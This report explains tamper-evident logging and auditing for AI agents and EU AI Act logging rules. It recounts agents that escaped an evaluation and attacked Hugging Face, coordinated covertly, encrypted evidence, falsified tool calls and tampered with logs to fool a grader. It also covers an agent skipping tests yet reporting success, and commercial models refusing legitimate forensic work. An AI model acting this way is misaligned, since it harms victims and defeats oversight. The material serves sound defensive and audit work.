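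The toy formula has only 997 possible fingerprints, so an editor could change 77 to 78, then change 905 to 874, and still end up with three entries and the fingerprint 424. Real systems use SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 bits long. There is no publicly known practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

### Signatures and the key

With a digital signature, whoever has the private key can sign an entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a separate recorder signs the entries for PAY-17, an editor who changes 77 to 78 can recompute the fingerprints but can't produce the matching signatures. The editor can still delete the last entry, and the signatures on the first two will stay valid.

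The agent must not hold the private key. If it did, it could rewrite the 10:06 entry and sign the new version, and the signature would make the false entry look more trustworthy. Storing the key in the agent's user account would have much the same result.

Some designs therefore give the key to other software. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the platform that operates the log signs the entries. *HANSARD* (2026) uses recorders that aren't agents and keep their keys in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer isolated from its other software.

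The company that runs the agent usually holds the signing key, so it can rewrite the log and sign it again. A valid signature is therefore good evidence that the agent or an outsider didn't tamper with the log, but weak evidence that the company didn't.

### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

To check just the 10:06 result against a fingerprint that a witness stored a million entries later, an auditor would have to work through every entry in the chain between them. A Merkle tree makes this check much quicker.

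transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the method with four records. The log computes a fingerprint for each record, then combines the first with the second and the third with the fourth. It combines the two results into a single fingerprint at the top, called the tree head. A change to any record changes the tree head too.

Suppose the 10:06 result is the second of four records. The auditor computes its fingerprint and asks the log-keeper for two others, the first record's and the combined one for the third and fourth. The auditor can then compute the tree head from the three fingerprints and compare it with the witness's copy. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the request, so a log of a million entries requires about 20. The auditor doesn't have to see the other entries, which is useful if they contain confidential data.

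Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a tree-based data structure for logs whose keeper may be dishonest. Auditors regularly ask the keeper to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw earlier. Crosby and Wallach reported handling more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits per second. Their method protects events recorded before the keeper became dishonest, but it may be unclear when that happened.

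Certificate Transparency later applied Merkle trees to public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A dishonest log-keeper could still show different versions of a log to different people, each valid by itself. *NovaFabric* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency called for users to compare the tree heads they received, but left the method for later. Under a separate proposal, several independent witnesses would sign each tree head before anyone accepted it. *NovaFabric* applies that approach to logs of agent sessions.

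### Current proposals for agents

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package by Brian Kuan that writes a hash-chained entry for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. A witness can store the number of entries and the latest fingerprint without receiving the entries. Kuan says most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

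*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent logs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Sharif submitted it as an individual, so it isn't an IETF standard. The August 2026 version expires in February 2027. Another draft, *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), lists at least seven proposals for similar records, including Sharif's.

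In Sharif's draft, the recorder labels each entry as written before, during or after the action. For actions with outside effects in high-risk AI systems, the draft requires one entry before the action, with the decision to allow it, and another afterwards with the result. On PAY-17, the first entry would help show that the shop authorized the 10:16 deployment in advance. But the recorder supplies the "before" label itself, so an auditor would want a timestamp from an outside service to compare with the deployment service's log.

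The draft also recommends a closing entry that includes the number of entries in the session. A log without this entry may have been cut short, although a crash could also leave it missing. Anyone who can recompute the chain can also write a new closing entry, so Sharif recommends storing the session's final fingerprint in a separate append-only system.

The draft is less clear about who should sign the entries. It now recommends that a component independent of the agent write and sign them in more trusted deployments, but its signing instructions and its defence against forged entries still use the agent's private key. A developer who followed those instructions would give the agent a key it shouldn't have.

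*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a public blockchain as the witness. Its prototype chains the entries, groups them into batches (100 entries each in most tests), builds a Merkle tree for each batch and publishes one fingerprint per batch on the blockchain. The entries stay off the blockchain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether tampering could be detected by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing those at the last entry. The Merkle tree caught all twenty changes because the recorder had already stored a fingerprint for the final batch. Only the blockchain exposed a fork, in which the log-keeper creates two valid histories with the same beginning.

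### Costs and hidden contents

These protections add little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder was also closing a batch and preparing a blockchain transaction. Sharif estimates about 2 milliseconds per signed entry, most of it for the signature. An outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so Sharif recommends requesting them in batches. An agent that makes 10,000 entries a day would need roughly 4 to 7 gigabytes a year. A model call usually takes seconds, so the added delay is a poor reason to leave a log unprotected.

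The cost depends heavily on which blockchain a company uses. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second with batches of 100, somebody could rewrite up to 100 seconds of entries before the fingerprint is published. Halving the batch size halves that time and doubles the cost. The projections assume particular fees, and most of the tests used synthetic events. The researchers didn't compare their system with ordinary timestamp services or signed summaries, so the results aren't evidence that a company needs a blockchain.

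A bigger drawback for auditors is that some of these logs contain little readable detail. To protect personal data, Sharif's draft forbids logging raw inputs and outputs and stores fingerprints of them instead. The 10:09 entry on PAY-17 would contain a fingerprint of the test command's parameters. An auditor who already had the command could confirm that it matched, but an auditor without it couldn't recover the skip option from the fingerprint. The *halo-record* package also keeps raw inputs out, though it adds a redacted summary.

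The shop would therefore need to keep the full commands elsewhere. Sharif allows a separate store for raw data, linked to the log by entry number. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the full contents and store them separately, so a company can give an auditor the key to a single entry. They acknowledge that if this store is lost, the published fingerprint still shows that a log existed but can't be used to restore the contents.

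Separating the contents from the chain makes deletion easier. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that can erase encrypted contents after a set period without invalidating the chain, because the chain uses only their fingerprints. The system also records the erasure in a new entry.

### Does a valid log prove what happened?

If the chain is valid and matches the witness's numbers, the reader can tell that nobody has changed the entries since the witness received those numbers. If there is an independent signature but no witness, the reader can tell that the entry is the one the recorder signed. Neither check shows that the recorder entered every event or that its entries were true.

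If the harness had never logged the 10:06 failures, the log would contain 412 and 905, with the fingerprints 412 and 716, and the witness would have received "2 entries, 716". If the harness had instead written 78 from the start, the witness would have received "3 entries, 455". Everything would match in both cases.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify the log as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain was still valid in all 28 runs.

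A log can also be incomplete without anyone trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the rejected reply nor the prompt. In one set of 28 runs with an unmodified SWE-agent, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made. A hash chain would not have revealed these omissions, because the missing calls were never logged.

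Zhao and colleagues (2026) continue Nian and colleagues' work in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* and prove that this problem is general. Suppose a company says that a person approved every email its agent sent in March, and the signed log contains three emails, each with an approval. The agent may have sent only those three, or it may also have sent a fourth, unapproved email that is missing from the log. The entries, signatures and witness's numbers would be identical in both cases, so no method that relies only on them can establish that every email had approval.

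Disproving the company's claim takes much less evidence. It only requires a reliable record of one email from the agent and a complete list of approvals that doesn't cover it. In an invented example by Zhao and colleagues, the mail server's log contains a fourth email that is missing from the agent's valid, signed log. The agent may not have sent that email, because a person could have used the same account.

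Kuan's package compares a log with the witness's numbers and reports a "completeness verdict". This check can reveal that an entry the witness had counted was removed, but it can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues, by contrast, say that completeness isn't one of their goals and that their recorder doesn't capture actions that bypass it.

*HANSARD* proposes that a recorder number events as they pass through it, so that an entry that later disappears leaves a gap in the numbering. This works only for events that reach the recorder. For other events, the auditor needs a second record that the harness didn't write.

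Dai and colleagues built software that ran outside the harness and recorded all traffic with the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Comparing this record with the harness's log exposed all 28 falsified logs. In a further test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, although it found calls missing from SWE-agent's logs in 15 of them. None of the runs lasted more than seven minutes, so the test is worth repeating on agents that work for hours.

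The second record also has to include evidence of what was changed. In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before sending it to the model, so the record of model traffic also contained the false result. The record of programs exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result, because it included each test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. On PAY-17, the exit code would expose a false report of the 10:06 run but probably not the skipped tests at 10:09, because test programs normally don't count skipped tests as failures.

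### Who should be the witness?

Where to store the fingerprints depends on whom the reader distrusts. If an organization distrusts only its agent, it can store them on another of its own servers, as long as the agent has no credentials for that server. If it also distrusts the team that runs the agent, someone outside that team should control the server. Sharif suggests a compliance team or an outside auditor, and recommends comparing the two copies every hour or day.

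Neither in-house arrangement would do much to convince a customer who distrusts the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that a log kept within the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator. Kuan likewise says that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers. Kuan plans to fund halo-record by running a witness service, so this is partly a sales argument, but it's still correct. A witness paid by the vendor would also have a reason to keep the vendor happy, like an auditor paid by its client.

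The customer could also be the witness. The shop would send the customer a count and a fingerprint at regular intervals, which would take almost no resources and reveal almost nothing about the work. When two companies' agents work together, each company could act as the other's witness. Maniatis and Baker (2002) proposed linking the histories of services that don't trust each other in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*.

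Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain is most useful when the two sides in a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral party beforehand. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They say a public log or a timestamp service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

The company that provides the model can be a useful witness because it may have the contents of the model calls as well as their fingerprints. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of all 708 model calls in a set of runs, and every copy matched their own record exactly. On PAY-17, the harness would have sent the 10:06 test output to the model, so the provider's copy could show the failures even if the shop's log omitted them. But the provider can't confirm anything the harness never sent. It also isn't independent if the dispute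 is about its own service and it both runs the harness and keeps the log, as Anthropic does with Managed Agents.

How often the witness receives a fingerprint of the log matters as much as the choice of witness. The work on PAY-17 took 13 minutes. If the witness received a fingerprint only at midnight, somebody at the shop would have had almost 14 hours to rewrite the log first. With a fingerprint every minute, the witness would have one covering the 10:06 failures by about 10:07, before the agent reran the tests. Somebody also has to notice if the fingerprints stop arriving, because an operator could delay them to gain time to rewrite the log.

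## How well can people reconstruct what an agent did?

Investigators can usually work out most of what an agent did if several separate logs survive and software helps them read the logs. Finding the step that made a job fail is harder, and even the best models in 2026 get it wrong about half the time on short logs and more often on long ones.

A person can read PAY-17's seven events in a minute, so it needs hardly any reconstruction. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved far more events. Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Reading one action a minute would take about 12 days without a break.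 Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups, but reading one group a minute would still take more than four days, about as long as the intrusion lasted.

### The logs at Hugging Face

Most of the reconstruction came from logs the agents left on an outside computer they were using. Hugging Face retrieved some of these while stopping the intrusion, then matched the commands in them with logs from its own servers. The figure of 17,600 therefore includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and the agents may have taken others.

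Language models did much of the reading in Hugging Face's investigation of an intrusion. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's analysis agents took hours instead of the usual days to put the events in order, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. That speed doesn't show how often the analysis was wrong.

Some of the evidence in the logs was unreadable because the agents had encrypted it. A language model helped decode most of it. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the consultancy noze, reports that a plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the passwords and keys that turned up after decoding. An auditor who searched the undecoded logs for a known password could easily have concluded that nobody had taken it.

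Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. It now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* points out that the company earns money from open models, so it has an interest in recommending them. The advice still seems sound for anyone who may need to audit a security incident, and testing a model on an old log beforehand takes little effort.

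### From one agent to 700

The public account changed a lot in six weeks. On 16 July, Hugging Face blamed an autonomous agent system but didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI connected the activity to its own evaluation on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. Hugging Face's detailed timeline, published on 27 July, still referred to "the agent". Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* did too, and reported that the agent had also used accounts on four other services.

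On 5 August, OpenAI revealed that its agents had been working together through a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three weeks later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had described "one or two agents", according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

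Hugging Face's timeline could be accurate about the actions and still give the wrong impression of who took them. Hundreds of agents sharing an outside computer and a set of stolen credentials probably look much like one agent to the victim. Telling them apart required OpenAI's separate log of each agent's run.

### How METR looked for gaps

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the message board's more than 70,000 messages and files, and eventually about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to one week of activity and could redact the report, though METR states that the report mentions every redaction important to its conclusions.

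The researchers used the message board to check for gaps in the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. They then had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those. A more thorough search by OpenAI traced six, so most of the relevant activity was evidently missing from the transcripts.

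OpenAI then provided a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action and another six to an agent that had probably sent them, leaving one unexplained. METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts included only a bit over 90% of that activity. Some transcripts ended too early, and others had lost a stretch when the agent's environment went back to an earlier state.

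An ordinary company could do the same on a small scale. The online shop could pick 100 deployments from its deployment service's log and look for each one in the agents' session logs. If it found only 80, it would know that roughly a fifth of its deployments were missing from the session logs, either because the logs were incomplete or because people had made those deployments by hand.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only approximate ones for the start and end of each run. METR looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the rest by assuming that entries were evenly spaced. If entry 100 happened at 10:04 and entry 160 at 10:10, entry 120 is a third of the way between them, so the estimate is 10:06:

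estimated time = 10:04 + 6 minutes × (120 − 100) / (160 − 100)

To test the method, METR hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger for times that are actually missing. The method is accurate enough to establish that the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but it might put the approval and the deployment on PAY-17 in the wrong order, because they were one minute apart.

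At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool a program that they expected to grade them. Every falsification METR found was a small, obvious test, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. Agents also edited or deleted logs inside their own environments, but this didn't affect METR's transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism.

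### AI agents as log readers

People could not have read these transcripts in the time available. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Even at a million tokens each, all 1,300 transcripts would have taken one person more than 30 working years to read.

METR used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. They went through every transcript 12 times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with logs. For each relevant entry, they wrote an explanation and gave a rating from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample, and wrote up what they found. Over the investigation, the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 of computing credits,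 which OpenAI provided for free.

Developers are building similar tools for routine work. *TraceSIR* (2026) divides the job among three agents: one condenses each log, one looks for the causes of problems, and one combines the results into a report. It works best on a moderate number of logs, and its quality depends on the underlying models.

METR's log readers missed things, including important ones. The first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, which METR learned of only from follow-up work. A search specifically for tampering then found the 96 transcripts, but still missed falsification by the agent that had started the message board. In another case, an analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time.

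The analysis also produced false alarms. One flagged case of tampering appeared to predate the message board, which METR now thinks was a mistake. An analysis agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When METR asked an agent to search for anything interesting, many of its claims didn't hold up, although it found some real conflicts between agents.

Some of the counts depended heavily on the wording of the question. By a narrow reading, at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches used looser criteria, which included some other ways of tampering with the grading, and gave about 50%. An auditor who is given only a percentage should ask for the exact instruction the model got and a few borderline cases.

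The analysis agents also tended to believe what they read. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and one analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

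GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, where it ran about 5% of the agents. METR had no specific evidence that the model lied in its analysis, but doubts it would have noticed a lie. Having a different company's model repeat some of the searches would be an obvious precaution, though two models can miss the same things.

METR's account is valuable because it reports these mistakes, but it gives no overall error rate. To estimate one, people need to read a random sample of the logs that the software flagged, to see how many flags were false, and another of the logs it didn't flag, to see how much it missed.

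The second sample can be weak evidence. Suppose people had read 60 of the roughly 1,200 transcripts not flagged for falsification and found no falsification. As a rule of thumb, if *n* random checks find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Here that is 5%, or about 60 falsified transcripts. Checking 300 would lower the limit to 1%, or about 12 transcripts, but reading that many logs of this length would take years.

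People can sample shorter passages instead, as METR did, but a message or a line of reasoning from the middle of a run often made little sense without the surrounding context. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its agents' errors. It also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible without the agents.

### Finding the decisive error

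An auditor who knows what happened may still need to know which step made the job fail. *ReCast* (2026) describes this as considerably harder than noticing that the job failed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a test of this called Who&When, which uses logs of failed jobs on which several agents worked together. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the test has 184 logs, each labelled with its decisive error.

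In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) define the decisive error as the earliest step where a correction would lead the job to succeed if it continued from there.

Suppose the two tests on PAY-17 failed because the checkout page still sent its own retry limit of three. The agent could have saved the job by changing both settings at 10:04, or by investigating the failures at 10:09 instead of skipping the tests. The decisive error is the earlier of the two, the incomplete edit at 10:04. Identifying it is useful for repairing the agent, but it doesn't measure blame. The edit was an ordinary oversight, and the shop would probably be more worried that the agent skipped the tests.

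The labels are also less reliable than they look, because experts judged what would have happened after a correction and nobody reran the jobs to check.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three methods for identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. The best result was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than guessing. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested the broader task of finding and classifying errors in 148 long logs that people had annotated. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

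Current models do much better on Who&When. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave these results in October for models that simply received a prompt and the log:

| Model | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 82.1% |
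| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 67.9% |

The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29, so a random guess would be right about 11% of the time on the short logs and 3% on the long ones. The reported scores match test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8's lead on the long logs is one answer, 11 correct against 10, which means very little. But the improvement since 2025 is too large to be due to chance.

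Specialised methods can improve results by a few points. Liao and colleagues start at the step where the failure becomes visible and work backwards through the steps that supplied its information. A model then works forwards, marking where each error first appears, where later steps repeat it and where it is corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. The method beat the previous best step-level results by 3.45 points on the long logs and 4.40 on the short ones. A human auditor could follow the same procedure and would probably benefit too.

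Zheng and colleagues found signs that models' internal activity contains more information about the error than their answers do. They trained a simple statistical classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model, as it processed the logs. The classifier picked the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. This is promising, but the classifier learned from labelled failures in the same collection, so it may partly have learned where errors tend to occur in these systems. A company would need its own labelled failures to try it.

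When a model picks the wrong step, its answer may be far from the actual error. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) measured this distance for several methods using Qwen 7B. Most answers were within five steps of the error in the short logs, but many were more than 30 steps away in the long logs. An auditor who read only the passage around the model's answer in a long log would often miss the error. The newer models may miss by less, but their scores count only exact hits, so they don't show how far off the wrong answers were.

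Better logs could help as much as better readers. Nian and colleagues note that a log usually shows what each step did but not which earlier information it relied on, so the reader has to guess the connections. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to record these connections whenever it moves information, for example when it compacts a conversation or restores an earlier state. They planted faults in 240 runs and found that such records revealed causes and violations that ordinary tool logs did not. Because the faults were planted, the right answers were known, but real faults may be messier.

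### When the log is missing

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct part of what an agent did from material it left elsewhere. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat-intelligence team found two public repositories where the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had stored material. The team retrieved 510 of 544 items, including the agents' own tools and the output of their commands. These items were enough to reconstruct some of the activity command by command, but the uploads covered less than nine hours of an intrusion that lasted about 108 hours.

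Nian and colleagues report that in experiments they recovered part of the information about who was responsible without the conventional logs. But they warn that nobody can recreate evidence that was never captured. Text is hard to trace when it has no log and contains nothing that identifies the agent that wrote it. A company could prepare for this by hiding statistical marks in the text its agents write.

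A language model often has several suitable words to choose from, and software can nudge its choices towards a secret pattern that readers don't notice. To do this, a company needs enough control over the model to influence its word choices. To tell agents apart, it also needs a different pattern for each one, and it has to store the list of patterns somewhere that will outlast the logs. It can't add a pattern to text that has already been written.

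Short texts are especially hard to watermark because they contain so few words to adjust. "All tests pass" would be too short. Even a perfect watermark would only identify the agent that wrote the comment on PAY-17, without showing that it had skipped two tests.

### What happened and why

Hugging Face and METR both studied the July intrusion closely but disagreed about its purpose. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grading program worked so they could fool it. Copying files about the test fits both explanations, so a list of actions can't show which is right. METR had the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other, which are better evidence of their aims. But the agents wrote that reasoning themselves, and METR saw much of it through excerpts chosen by credulous AI readers.

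METR could see clearly in the transcripts that a large share of the agents stopped at almost the same moment around the start of 12 July, but it still doesn't know why.

METR's agreed scope did not include why the agents were disposed to behave this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models and examine their training data. That wasn't possible for the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

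METR found a likely part of the explanation for the cheating. An estimated 30 to 40% of the test's target programs are impossible to break into by the permitted route, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given one of these impossible tasks. Giving the same model only solvable tasks and checking whether it still cheated would test this, but the model has been switched off and would have to be turned back on first.

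## What must be kept, for how long, and who may read it?

From December 2027, EU law will require companies to log what some AI agents do and to keep the logs for at least six months. The rules won't cover most coding agents, including the one on PAY-17. A company largely decides what to keep for those agents, and privacy law often gives it more reason to delete a log than to keep it.

### Which agents are high-risk?

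The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies its logging rules only to high-risk systems. Some are safety components of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent is more likely to qualify as high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education and access to essential services.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that list of high-risk uses is exhaustive. It includes scoring a person's credit and filtering job applications, but not raising an online shop's payment retry limit. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* warns developers that their agent is "probably high-risk", which is fair for its own examples, such as filtering CVs, but much too broad for agents in general.

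Human approval doesn't take a system off the list. If the shop builds an agent that ranks job applicants and a manager approves every rejection, the agent still counts because its purpose is recruitment. A provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service) can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and a person's involvement can help show that the task is that narrow. But adding an approval step isn't enough by itself, and the exemption is never available if the system profiles people.

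If one agent collects the CVs, another summarises them and a third ranks them, the Commission would still assess all three together, provided their joint output materially influences the decision.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission would treat an agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertisements show the agent screening CVs. If the shop took a general-purpose agent that wasn't high-risk and changed its purpose to ranking applicants, the shop could take on the provider's duties.

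All of this comes from draft guidelines, and the final version won't be binding either. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the logs are for

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of ...". A report that an employee writes afterwards doesn't satisfy this. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes that the logs must serve:

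- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after it is on the market
- helping deployers, the organisations that use the system, monitor how it operates

Article 12 mostly leaves the choice of fields to the provider. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for an agent that ranks job applicants. That agent's log might satisfy one reading of the article and still lack the approver's name, so an auditor couldn't tell whether a rule requiring independent approval had been followed.

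Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. This could be useful for agents, whose logs are easy to misread. Good instructions would explain, for example, what a compaction marker leaves out and what a timestamp measures.

### The new dates

The logging rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Guides written before July, including Help Net Security's, still give the old date.

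If a high-risk system is on the market before its new date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore launch an applicant-ranking agent in November 2027 and have no logging duty under the Act until it significantly changed the agent's design. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change, particularly if it affects how the agent meets the Act's requirements, so the delay could be fairly short for agents that developers update often.

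### Two unfinished standards

A technical standard explaining what to log would make Article 12 easier for companies to follow. The two relevant standards are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the first as the technical specification and the second as the part that connects it to EU law. If the EU officially lists the European standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

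In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage. The European draft went out for comments and a vote on 28 May, and the catalogue entry for *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European standards body CEN, forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. If CEN meets that date, companies would have six months before the Annex III rules start. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, notes that the standards requested for high-risk systems missed two earlier deadlines. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

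The European draft already indicates what regulators may expect. It defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Many auditors would want a higher standard, because an applicant-ranking agent's log could meet this one without showing why the agent put one applicant last.

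The draft's definition of "event" is more demanding because it includes an expected change that doesn't happen. If a rejection needs a manager's approval and none arrives, the missing approval could be an event to log. Logging it would help an auditor tell an approval that never arrived from one that arrived but wasn't recorded.

### Do the logs have to be tamper-proof?

Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-proof. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* says compliance logs must be immutable, but this is advice to security managers, and the Act has no such wording.

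A writer for Help Net Security argues that companies need this protection anyway, because a regulator may ask six months later for proof that nobody has changed the log. The writer, who also develops a tool that signs agent logs, says the log's evidentiary value is "zero" without that proof. That is an exaggeration, since an unsigned log that agrees with the deployment service's records is still decent evidence.

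But there is good reason to protect the logs more than the Act requires, because it leaves them with the provider and the deployer, the companies a regulator would be investigating. If the shop faces a fine over its applicant-ranking agent, it has a motive to edit the log and probably the passwords to do so. Regularly sending fingerprints of the log to an outside witness would be an easy way to make later edits detectable, though it wouldn't reveal applicants that the harness had never logged.

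### Six months can be too short

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, usually at least six months. Financial firms can keep these logs with the records that financial regulation already requires.

Suppose the shop's agent rejects an applicant on 3 January 2028. The minimum period ends on 3 July. The applicant might suspect discrimination only a year later, after comparing experiences with other people, and by then the shop could lawfully have deleted the log. The draft European standard partly addresses this. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to make sure logs last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it.

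The mismatch is larger under the 2026 regulation, which gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, five years from an infringement to fine companies within its remit. If a company deletes its logs after six months, neither the company nor the AI Office might be able to prove how the agent behaved during the remaining four and a half years. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but the order can't recover logs that have already been deleted.

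The logging controls from NIST, the US standards agency, let each organisation choose its own retention period, which should be long enough to support later investigations. Federal agencies must follow these controls, as must companies that sell them cloud services through the FedRAMP programme, which can set its own minimum retention period. An ordinary online shop can treat the controls as good advice.

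### When the supplier's copy expires first

A company can be required to keep logs for at least six months while its software deletes them after one month. If the shop had built its applicant-ranking agent on Claude Code and kept the default 30-day limit, the software would have deleted the 3 January log on 2 February, five months before the minimum period ended.

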